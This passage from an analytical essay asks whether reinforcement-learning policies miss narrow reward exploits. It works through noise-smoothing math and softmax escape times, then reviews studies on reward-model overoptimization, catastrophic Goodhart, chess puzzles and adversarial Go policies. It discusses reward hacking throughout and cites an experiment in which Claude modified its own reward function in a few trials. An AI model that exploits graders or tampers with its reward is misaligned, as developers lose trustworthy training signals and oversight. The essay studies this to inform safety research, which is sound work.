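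For a peak shaped like a bell curve, R(a) = H · exp(−|a − c|²/(2w²)), this average has an exact form. It is another bell curve with the same centre c, a width of √(w² + σ²), and a height of

H · (w/√(w² + σ²))^d

where d is the number of action dimensions. Noise much smaller than w hardly changes the peak, while noise much larger than w flattens it.

Suppose one peak has height 1 and width 1, and a distant one has height 5 and width 0.05. After blurring, their heights are:

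| Noise σ | Broad peak, d = 1 | Narrow peak, d = 1 | Broad peak, d = 10 | Narrow peak, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 4.3 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.2 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.0000000005 |

In one dimension, the narrow peak becomes the taller of the two once σ falls below about 0.25. In ten dimensions, σ has to fall to about 0.03, less than the width of the peak, because an action must be right in all ten dimensions at once and each dimension reduces the narrow peak's height by the same factor.

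A taller peak has no effect on a policy whose samples never land on it. If the two peaks are three units apart in one dimension and the policy starts on the broad one with σ = 0.2, the narrow peak is taller after blurring, at 1.2 against 0.98. But it adds only about 10^−46 to the blurred reward at the policy's position. Raising σ to 1 increases that contribution to about 0.003, but it also lowers the narrow peak to 0.25, which removes its advantage. The policy then settles about 0.03 units from the centre of the broad peak.

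The formula assumes an isolated peak. If a narrow peak rises from a broad slope, the slope remains after the blurring, and training follows it towards the top. An exploit has this shape if doing it badly already earns a little extra reward, and noise gives little protection against such exploits.

### Costs and benefits of the blur

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, showed that the blurred value of an action obeys the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads. The average action μ corresponds to position and σ² to time. Ripples fade at a rate that grows with the square of their frequency, so noise removes fine detail first. A noisy policy therefore has a smoothness bias regardless of its network.

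Some blurring of the reward is useful. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to stand, using noise levels of 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, with five random seeds for each. Training succeeded at 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.005 the reward stayed too jagged to follow, and at 5 the blurring removed the solution.

Their clearest failure involved a simulated drone with two propellers, which stays level only if both push equally hard. The reward peaks sharply at the right policy. The researchers computed that policy with a standard method from control engineering and started training from it. Performance collapsed after one epoch and never recovered. This is a very clear case of noise making a policy miss a narrow optimum, since the policy began on it. But this optimum was the behaviour the designers wanted, so noise makes training miss narrow intended solutions as readily as narrow exploits.

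Many training methods adjust the noise along with μ. Wang and colleagues proved that, in a single situation, the blurred reward has no strict local maximum while any noise remains, so if training converges to such a maximum, the final policy must be deterministic. Across many situations the slopes can cancel, so the proof doesn't guarantee a good policy overall. In the two-peak example, a policy on the broad peak raises its average score from 0.71 at σ = 1 towards 1 by reducing its noise. This also restores the narrow peak to its full height, but by then the policy's samples are even less likely to reach it.

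Reducing the noise amounts to running the heat equation backwards, from a smooth temperature pattern to the sharper one that produced it. This problem is ill-posed. Wang and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily small change to the smooth pattern can leave the backward equation with no solution. When the reward is jagged, two noisy policies that differ only slightly may therefore end up very different. Noise can keep a policy away from sharp optima, but this protection is likely to become unpredictable as the noise falls.

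### Rewards that are jagged at every scale

A network can be smooth while the reward, as a function of its weights, is not. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, studied this in chaotic systems, where a small difference δ between two states grows to about δ · e^(λt) after t steps. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Training usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1. If

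λ > −ln γ

then differences between trajectories grow faster than discounting shrinks them, and the total reward may have no slope for gradient descent to follow. With γ = 0.99, a very common choice, any λ above about 0.01 per step meets the condition.

To test for this, the researchers sampled many policies around a starting policy and measured how the scores varied as the sampled weights spread out. They used this to estimate an exponent that is 1 or more for a smooth function and lower for a jagged one. The exponent was about 1 for an ordinary pendulum and about 0.43 for the acrobot, a chaotic pendulum with two links. For the one-legged robot, the reward along one direction in weight space was nearly a straight line with γ = 0.8 and completely jagged with γ = 0.99.

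These results weaken any argument that infers smooth training directly from a smooth network. They matter most for simulated physics and less for language models, where the total reward is smooth because text of limited length has a finite number of possible states.

### Randomness can free a trapped policy

Many training methods add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, which is usually said to help by encouraging exploration. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, found that the bonus also helps when the gradient is calculated exactly, with no sampling error. Their agent moved on a five-by-five grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. Without the bonus, about 25% of random starting points led to the worse policy. The two solutions lay in flat regions of weight space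 with a valley of bad policies between them. An entropy bonus that faded during training reduced the share of runs ending in the worse policy to zero.

Ahmed and colleagues also varied the policy's noise on three simulated robots. In Hopper and Walker, noisier policies learned faster and finished with average rewards two to eight times as high as the least noisy policy's. In HalfCheetah, more noise had little effect on final rewards. They concluded that the effect depends heavily on the environment. With five seeds per setting, they described their trends as qualitative.

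This randomness can make exploits harder or easier to find. It blurs isolated peaks, but it also connects solutions that a nearly deterministic policy couldn't move between. If the larger reward on the grid had come from an exploit, the same bonus would have led every run to it.

### Rare actions and escape times

A language model chooses among discrete options, so the width of its noise matters less than its propensity to produce an exploit at the start. A softmax policy gives each action a number θ(a), called a logit, and makes the action's probability proportional to e^θ(a). When training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, each logit changes at a rate that Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, write as

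dθ(a)/dt = π(a) · U(a)

Here π(a) is the action's probability, and U(a) is its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The factor π(a) makes rare actions slow to learn, however good they are.

Suppose there are only two actions, an exploit with probability p and an ordinary action that earns Δ less. The exploit's advantage is (1 − p)Δ and the ordinary action's is −pΔ, so the gap between their logits grows at the rate 2p(1 − p)Δ. The probability p changes at p(1 − p) times that rate, which gives

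dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ

While the exploit's probability p is small, it grows at a rate proportional to p². If p starts at a small value ε, it takes about 1/(2εΔ) units of time to reach one half.

The natural gradient instead measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, not how much its logits change. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that the resulting update multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × advantage), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The gap between the logits now grows at a constant rate Δ, however rare the exploit is. This gives dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ, so the escape time is about ln(1/ε)/Δ.

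With Δ = 1, the times to reach one half compare as follows:

| Starting probability ε | Plain gradient | Natural gradient | Average samples to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 54 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 506 | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

One unit of time is one step with a step size of 1, and smaller steps take proportionally longer. Step sizes aren't comparable between the two methods, so growth down each column is more informative than the ratio between columns.

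Under the plain gradient, the exploit rate stays too low to notice for nearly all the time it takes to learn the exploit. Going from one in a million to two in a million takes 250,000 units of time, half the total, while going from 1% to 50% takes 54. A developer who plotted the exploit rate would see a flat line and then a sudden jump. A long run without exploits is therefore weak evidence that the policy will never learn one.

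### Waiting for the first success

Both escape times assume an exact gradient, which includes a small contribution from every action, even those the policy has never tried. In practice, the policy has to sample the exploit first, which takes 1/ε samples on average. If ε is one in a million, the chance of seeing no exploit in the first million samples is about 37%, and about three million samples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If each training step uses 1,000 samples and the grader always accepts the exploit, exposure is 0.001 per step, and the first rewarded exploit arrives after about 1,000 steps on average.

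The natural gradient shortens the climb but not the wait for the first success. It would make an exact sequence of ten joystick moves dominant in only about 29 units of time, but a policy that plays at random would need 3.6 trillion attempts, on average, to produce the sequence once.

Progress can be fast after the first success. If training takes a plain gradient step of size 1 based on a single sample, with a reward of 1 for the exploit and 0 otherwise, one success multiplies the odds of the exploit by about e², or 7.4. The next success should then come about seven times sooner. Averaging over a large batch dilutes this effect, but some algorithms for language models rescale the rewards within each group of samples, which gives a lone success more weight.

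These calculations don't depend on the width of a peak. An exploit that works only with one exact string and one that works in a thousand different wordings are equally hard to discover if the policy is equally unlikely to produce either. Narrow exploits are often rare, but how rare depends on the policy's initial behavior.

### Published results on plateaus

The 1/ε scaling agrees with published theory. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, on some problems with K actions, softmax gradient ascent stays in a suboptimal region for a number of steps proportional to K. If the initial policy is uniform, the best action has probability ε = 1/K, so the number of steps is also proportional to 1/ε. For the natural gradient, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a convergence rate that does not depend on the number of actions.

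Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the plain gradient eventually reaches the best action if the gradient is exact. After t steps, the remaining gap in reward is at most on the order of 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability of the best action during training. This upper bound allows an escape time as long as 1/ε², but the exact two-action time is much shorter.

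With three actions, the policy can also get stuck on a suboptimal action for a long time. Mei and colleagues used rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which can stand for an exploit, an honest solution and a failure, respectively. A policy that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 for these actions converged quickly to the best one. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy moved towards the second-best action, and Mei and Osband report that it took more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

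The logit equation explains the detour. The average reward at the second starting point is about 0.15, so both good actions have large advantages, but the honest solution is five times as common, so its logit rises more than four times as fast as the exploit's. Once the honest solution dominates, the exploit's advantage falls to just over 0.1, and its small probability slows its logit further. The remaining failures make the honest solution even harder to escape, because they pull the average reward below 0.9, which keeps the honest solution's advantage positive. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this effect a gravity well.

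This mechanism could make ordinary training miss a higher-reward exploit for a long time, even without a smoothness bias. But it favours whichever high-reward action is more common at the start. If the model is better at cheating than at solving the problem, as can happen on hard tasks, the same mechanism can keep it using the exploit.

When there are many states, the delay can be far longer. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of states in which the right choice at each state depends on what the policy does at others. The logit of the best action at a state keeps falling until training has progressed at the state two places earlier in the chain. Exploits that need several coordinated steps might resemble this chain, although it is a worst case designed to be difficult.

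Such delays also slow the learning of legitimate skills, so developers would like to remove them. Mei and Osband propose a rule that gives little weight to actions with negative advantage, especially rare ones, which removes the influence of the failures in the three-action trap. They describe the escape time as logarithmic in the starting ratio of probabilities, but their bound also has a factor of 1/ε₀, where ε₀ is the total probability of everything except the dominant action. With two actions, ε₀ is the exploit's probability, and the new rule starts no faster than the plain gradient. The rule therefore helps when bad alternatives cause the delay, but a rare exploit that competes only with the dominant action is still slow to learn.

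### Do agents learn from rewards they never visit?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner used the gap between exact gradients and real sampling to argue that reinforcement learning need not produce agents that seek reward for its own sake. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy require the agent to try every action. Real agents don't explore like that, and an agent that did would quickly kill itself. Turner gave the example of a person who would find drugs on the other side of the world extremely rewarding. An algorithm that met the theorems' conditions would force the person to travel there, but ordinary learning would not, because the drugs can't reinforce any behavior until the person tries them.

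In the discussion below the essay, Turner described an agent trained with a reward of 1 for each raspberry it collects. A blueberry worth 100 lies at the end of a maze. The agent might foresee that getting the blueberry would change what it wants, and so avoid the maze. Its probability of reaching the blueberry would then be zero, as would every update toward it. This is the case ε = 0 in the two-action formula, where the agent never begins to escape. A softmax policy never assigns a probability of exactly zero, which let Mei and colleagues prove that it always converges. But for an agent that will take a billion samples, a probability of one in 10^20 is effectively zero.

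Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies, and noted that people working on alignment at AI laboratories already discuss whether they could exploit this weakness. He doubted that anyone could say in advance which policies it would miss. He argued that if one policy has a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to learn it, even though the loss landscape may be irregular. He asked why the same scepticism would not also predict that GPT-3, which presumably began with simple statistical associations, could never start to represent the meanings of words. Turner replied that predicting text is supervised learning, which supplies an exact gradient towards the right output, whereas reinforcement learning does not.

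Christiano also questioned whether the agent has to explore at all, since reward and task completion differ even during ordinary, intended behaviour unless the reward signal is perfect. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, distinguished two cases. If reward and the intended goal differ only when the AI seizes control of the reward, an agent might well never visit that situation, but it is much less plausible that it would avoid small differences that are always present. An AI that learns from human ratings, for instance, can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer the rater will like most.

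Turner's and Christiano's positions on this point largely concern different exploits. Turner's argument applies to an exploit far from anything the policy does, like the isolated peak with σ = 0.2, while Christiano's applies to one at the top of a slope, where each slightly more flattering answer earns slightly more reward. Neither argument depends on whether the network is smooth.

A commenter, jacob_cannell, objected to the raspberry example. He argued that an agent that can predict how the blueberry would change it can also predict the reward of 100, and that any sensible planning agent would go and get it. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would do so. Turner replied that people recognise and avoid addictive habits, and that the example was only meant to show that such avoidance is possible. Turner did not know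 when an agent would behave that way. EfficientZero's planning aims at predicted reward, so the bet seems a good one, but the argument applies less to a language model whose planning may serve some other aim. The objection still weakens the smoothness argument, because a planner can reach a distant peak by reasoning, without first landing on it by chance.

### A pretrained policy has a head start

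The escape calculations take ε as given, and theorists often start from a policy that chooses at random. A language model starts reward training after pretraining on a great deal of text, including text about tests, graders and people who cheat, so it may already give a noticeable probability to strategies that random sampling would essentially never produce. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdrew one of the 2022 arguments because pretrained models already know about reward. The argument was that agents would not know about reward early in training, so there would be no thoughts about it to reinforce. Turner still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce an agent that mainly seeks the reward signal, and stressed that the original essay did not concern unintended solutions such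 as hard-coding test answers.

A language model's noise also differs from a robot's. Two samples for the same prompt may follow entirely different plans, so sampling can jump between strategies that are far apart. Wang and colleagues' successful double-pendulum experiment illustrates why the starting point matters. The system can behave chaotically, but they began close to a stabilizing policy, and 50 epochs of training were enough to reach one.

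Most of the convergence theory also assumes that each situation has its own logits. In a network the situations share weights, so an exploit can spread from an easy task to a hard one where the policy had never sampled it. But Mei and Osband constructed an example in which sharing weights between conflicting situations leaves their rule stuck at a suboptimal policy. In a test on handwritten digits with a real network, the rule still recovered from bad starting points faster than the plain gradient did.

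Training may reinforce a behavior even if it is very rare at first. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually nudged Claude towards modifying its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as evidence that such systems don't care to tamper with their reward, which may be right. But at that rate, about one in 4,000, a further round of training with 1,000 samples per step would produce tampering about once every four steps. If tampering earned extra reward, training would start to reinforce it.

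## Experiments that set trained policies against stronger optimizers

Theory doesn't settle how much trained policies miss, or whether they miss mostly exploits, as the smoothness argument implies, or ordinary skill. Researchers can test this by giving a stronger optimizer the same objective. In these experiments, stronger optimizers exploit errors more, but trained policies already exploit many of them, and much of what the policies miss is skill. These results support a weaker claim than the smoothness argument makes.

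### A better optimizer for simulated robots

In many robot-control algorithms, the policy learns from a value network instead of directly from rewards. The network estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s, and the policy learns to output actions with high estimates. The estimates are wrong in places, so these ordinary algorithms train the policy on a flawed objective.

Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, compared two kinds of policy on such estimates. An ordinary policy network reads the situation and outputs λ, the mean and spread of a distribution over actions:

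λ ← f(s)

An iterative policy starts from a default guess for λ, works out the slope of the objective J at that guess, and feeds both into the network to get a better guess:

λ ← f(s, λ, ∇J)

The iterative policy does this five times before acting. J is the estimated value plus a bonus for randomness. Training still fixes the weights of f in advance, but the policy also gets feedback about its current situation, so it falls between amortized and direct optimization.

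The iterative policy matched or beat the ordinary one on every simulated robot, with five random seeds each. To check the value estimates, the researchers collected 100 pairs of situations and actions with a random policy, then compared the network's estimates with the returns the agent got when run from those points. At the standard settings, the iterative policy's value network overestimated returns by more than the ordinary policy's did, and the iterative policy changed faster during training.

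Those standard settings already include a defence. The algorithm trains two value networks and learns from

Q̂ = μ − βσ

where μ is the average of the two estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and β is a penalty on disagreement. With β = 1 this is just the lower of the two estimates. If the networks estimate 10 and 14, for example, β = 1 gives 10 and β = 2.5 gives 7. Raising β to 2.5 reduced the iterative policy's overestimation and made its training more stable. (On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the researchers used 1.5.) The ordinary policy got no benefit from a higher penalty, so they left it at 1. This is fairly good evidence for one part of the smoothness argument, since the weaker optimizer needed less protection from the same kind of error.

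The comparison doesn't isolate how much each policy exploits a fixed flawed objective, though, because the value network learns partly from its own estimates of the actions that the policy picks. An optimizer that finds overestimates therefore also feeds them back into the network, and the measured bias combines the two effects.

Marino and colleagues also estimated the amortization gap by running 100 steps of gradient ascent on the objective from the policy's output in each of 100 situations. The iterative policy had the smaller gap on average, but even the ordinary policy's gap was small relative to the objective and had a negligible effect on its test performance. Better optimization mostly helped during training, by taking the agent to more valuable situations. A gap this small suggests that the policies missed few large exploits. However, the researchers measured it with separate value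 networks for each policy, and these networks may be biased. The search would also miss any peak that can't be reached by climbing from the policy's output.

In another test, they took an iterative policy trained with one kind of value estimate and gave it a different kind, based on a learned model of the robot's movements. Without further training, it performed as well as an agent built around the new estimates. An ordinary policy can't do this, because its input contains nothing about the objective. The result is relevant to the worry that a model may learn a habit of searching, because a policy that has learned to improve its actions against a given objective could exploit errors in a new one without having met them in training.

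### Policies stuck on the wrong peak

Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, studied how local search misses distant peaks in the value function. Their policies output a single action, which training adjusts to increase its estimated value. They made some simulated robot tasks harder by letting only actions inside certain spheres have any effect. This gave the value function many separate peaks, and a single policy often settled on a low one.

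Their remedy was to train several policies in sequence. If the first policy proposes action a₀, the second one climbs a modified function:

Ψ(s, a) = max{Q(s, a), Q(s, a₀)}

The method takes the estimated value of the first policy's action and raises every lower estimate to that level, which removes all the lower peaks. The next policy is trained on estimates raised to the level of the best action so far, and the agent then takes whichever proposed action has the highest estimate. Flat regions give a policy no slope to follow, so the researchers trained another network to approximate the raised estimates smoothly.

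Across seven tasks with ten seeds each, this method did better overall than a single policy, an ensemble of policies, or an evolutionary search over actions. In the most useful test for the smoothness argument, Jain and colleagues trained an agent with three policies to near-optimal performance, then removed two of the policies. Performance fell a lot, even though the value network stayed the same. A policy can therefore miss much higher peaks even when its objective is accurate. Periodically resetting an ordinary agent's weights, which helps when early experience has trapped an agent, made no improvement on the one task where they tried it.

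This is strong evidence that trained policies can underfit the extremes of an objective. But the peaks they missed corresponded to good behaviour, and agents that found them earned more real reward. On the unrestricted robots, whose value functions are simpler, a single policy did as well as the sequence. The obstacle was the shape of the value function over actions, not the smoothness of the policy network. The researchers also stopped adding noise to actions while training the value network, a standard step that blurs differences between neighbouring actions. This was one of the changes that helped most. As with Fourier features, a developer who only wanted better robots would have reason to adopt the stronger optimizer.

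### Comparing optimizers at the same proxy score

A stronger optimizer usually reaches a higher proxy score, and raising that score can make outputs worse whichever method is used. To test whether the optimization method has a separate effect, researchers have to compare outputs with equal proxy scores.

In the toy experiment with two small networks, from the discussion of rockets and the Mississippi, the researchers took a million random points and a gradient-optimized copy of each, and sorted them all by proxy score into bands 0.01 wide. Within a band, the optimized points scored lower on the true objective than the random ones, except when the proxy had learned the true objective's slopes.

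They also drew 100 random points and kept the one with the highest proxy score, instead of taking gradient steps. Within each band of proxy scores, points chosen this way had the same true scores as ordinary random points. This must be so, because the selection uses only the proxy score. Best-of-n is therefore a neutral baseline for interpreting later work. It can do harm by reaching a score at which the proxy is misleading, but among points with that score, it is no more likely than random sampling to pick the bad ones.

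*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning in GPT-3 series language models, which are far weaker than current ones. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimized a policy on a proxy and measured the policy's gold score.

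They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes them than the old one did. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n the divergence is at most

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

so the best of 1,000 answers is about 6 nats away, and the best of 60,000 about 10. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

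best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

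Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same amount of improvement, and also for the same amount of over-optimization. This doesn't show that trained policies are especially slow to find exploits, because they were equally slow to find real improvements. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. A policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

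Plotting the gold score against the proxy score removes this problem, and the two methods looked similar on that plot. Reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. If smoothness made a trained policy miss exploits, its proxy score would have to come from real quality, and its gold score should be higher throughout. The early part of training contradicts this, and the later part mildly supports it. The gold score eventually fell with both methods, so the trained policy didn't miss all of the proxy's errors.

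Gao and colleagues think most of this fall was extremal Goodhart, giving answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is always better. In other experiments in the same environment, optimized policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. This exploit is extreme but not narrow, like flooding the workplace in Yudkowsky's cauldron example.

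They also tested two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If a smaller network's cruder fit kept it away from exploits, the larger one should have over-optimized more. The researchers note that two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The quality of the proxy had a clearer effect, since larger reward models and more comparison data both reduced over-optimization.

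Best-of-n is also a limited stand-in for a strong optimizer because it can choose only among answers that the starting policy produces. Even with n = 60,000, it will usually miss an exploit that the policy produces with a probability of one in a million. Finding out whether answers too rare for best-of-n to find earn extreme rewards takes a different kind of search.

### Extreme rewards in very rare answers

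Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied such answers in theory and then searched for them. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. Their theoretical results depend on how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, the probability of an error above t falls at least as fast as some exponential in t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so huge errors are still rare but far more likely than in a light-tailed one.

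Developers often penalize KL divergence from the starting model to stop a policy from drifting into exploits. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, because some policies then have arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, these policies do no better on it than the starting model, a failure the researchers call catastrophic Goodhart.

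The construction is simple. Take the answers with an error above t, and make a policy that gives one of them with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward whatever t is. The KL cost is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of how much it has grown. Suppose that in the heavy-tailed case the starting probability of such an answer is 1/t³, and in the light-tailed case it is e^(−t):

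| Error size t | New probability | Heavy tail: starting probability | Heavy tail: KL cost (nats) | Light tail: starting probability | Light tail: KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10^9 | 0.15 | 1 in 10^434 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.0003 | 1 in 10^434,294 | 10 |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the exploit becomes more extreme, while with a light tail it stays near 10 nats. The policy in the second row uses its exploit so rarely that a test with a few thousand prompts would probably miss it.

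Training may not find such a policy, however. In the second row, a policy that draws 1,000 samples per training step would take about 10^15 steps on average to produce its first such answer. Here the policy with the smaller KL divergence is also harder to find, so closeness in KL divergence is a very poor guide to what training can reach. Kwa and colleagues note more generally that catastrophic policies are only one of many families of policies that score well, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case true value might grow too.

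A policy could still learn to exploit a heavy tail in stages. In the same example, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 samples, which is often enough for training to reinforce it. The policy can then progress to larger errors if the answers with those errors resemble answers with smaller ones, but not if each large error is isolated. The theorem does not distinguish these cases, because it concerns only how often errors of each size occur.

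The researchers then looked at the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

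Sampling explores the far tail poorly, so they also searched it directly with an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise the reward, guided by the reward model's gradients. The best sequence it found scored about 2.24, while the chat model's answers averaged about 0.33. The chat model's probability of writing this sequence was about 1 in 10^582. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, but its KL divergence from the chat model would be about 13 nats, more than that from picking the best of 60,000 answers.

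This sequence is closer than most real cases to the kind of exploit the smoothness argument describes. It is a peculiar string that ordinary training would never find, though the policy's low propensity to produce it is enough to explain why. Finding it also brought little benefit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a longer or better search might find a worse exploit, and light-tailed rewards suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

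Their results also seem to conflict with the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty lets true value grow without limit. They suspect that the independence assumption fails, because the answers with the largest errors also tend to be worse. They also suggest that better search might reveal heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors. If they are right about independence, the damage came from common errors, such as overrating long answers, and did not require any rare, extreme answers.

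### Chess positions with one right answer

Tactical chess positions are a good test of whether an amortized policy finds narrow optima. Many have one winning move among about thirty legal ones, and strong search programs can verify the best move in most of them.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games and had the search program Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They trained networks to predict these estimates. To play, each network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without looking further ahead. They then tested the networks on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the network found the entire sequence of moves. The training data contained 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions.

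The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of the puzzles. Stockfish solved 99.8% with the time limit used for the training data. Two other programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, learned by playing against themselves, and for these Ruoss and colleagues could compare the trained networks with and without search:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
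|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Leela's policy network, which proposes a move directly, failed on 11.4% of puzzles. With search, the program failed on only 0.4%. So the policy missed some narrow optima that search found, as the smoothness argument predicts, but it solved nearly nine in ten puzzles without search.

The networks that learned from Stockfish failed on fewer puzzles as they got larger, from 11.1% with 9 million parameters to 5.5% with 136 million and 4.6% with 270 million. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether even larger networks would close the remaining gap. They also varied the depth of a small network while keeping its parameter count fixed. Accuracy was much better with eight or more layers than with two or four, and it levelled off at around 16. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from the limited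 number of calculation steps a network can do in one pass.

Winning is the real goal in chess, so missing these moves made the network a weaker player. The experiment also made learning easier than reinforcement learning does, because Stockfish supplied the value of every move and the network didn't have to discover it. Self-play programs get similar help from their own search. During training, the search finds good moves that the policy would have missed, and the policy learns to imitate them. If the objective were flawed, the same procedure would teach the policy any exploits the search found, which could include narrow ones the policy would never sample on its own.

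The strongest network had a rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers offer several explanations, including that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable and that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more heavily than humans do. If the second explanation is right, a network can do well on average and still make errors that a stronger opponent will find.

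### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, which might seem likely to expose its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

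The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then programmed KataGo not to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They then trained a different adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until a move or so before the capture.

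The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Yet it beat KataGo even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to for superhuman play. The adversary examined 600 positions per move throughout:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

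The result supports the smoothness argument in one respect. A very strong trained policy had missed a winning strategy that was available in every game it played, and so had the copy of itself it faced in self-play. As far as Wang and colleagues know, people had also used KataGo heavily for years without exploiting this weakness.

But another trained policy found the trap, using much the same learning method and less computation. This adversary used some search, so it was not a purely amortized policy, but searching more than 600 positions per move gave it no further advantage and may even have weakened it. Its strength seems to have come mostly from what it had learned. It differed from KataGo in its training objective and its opponent. KataGo had learned from games in which neither side was trying to build this trap, whereas the adversary was rewarded for anything that beat KataGo.

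The researchers also had to help the adversary win its first games. An untrained adversary would lose nearly every game against the full program and so would learn little from the results. They started it against an early version of KataGo without search and moved to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold. This curriculum let the adversary approach the exploit through gradual improvements rather than having to find it all at once. Like KataGo, the adversary also learned to predict other features of the game, such as who will own each point on the board, so it could learn even from games it lost.

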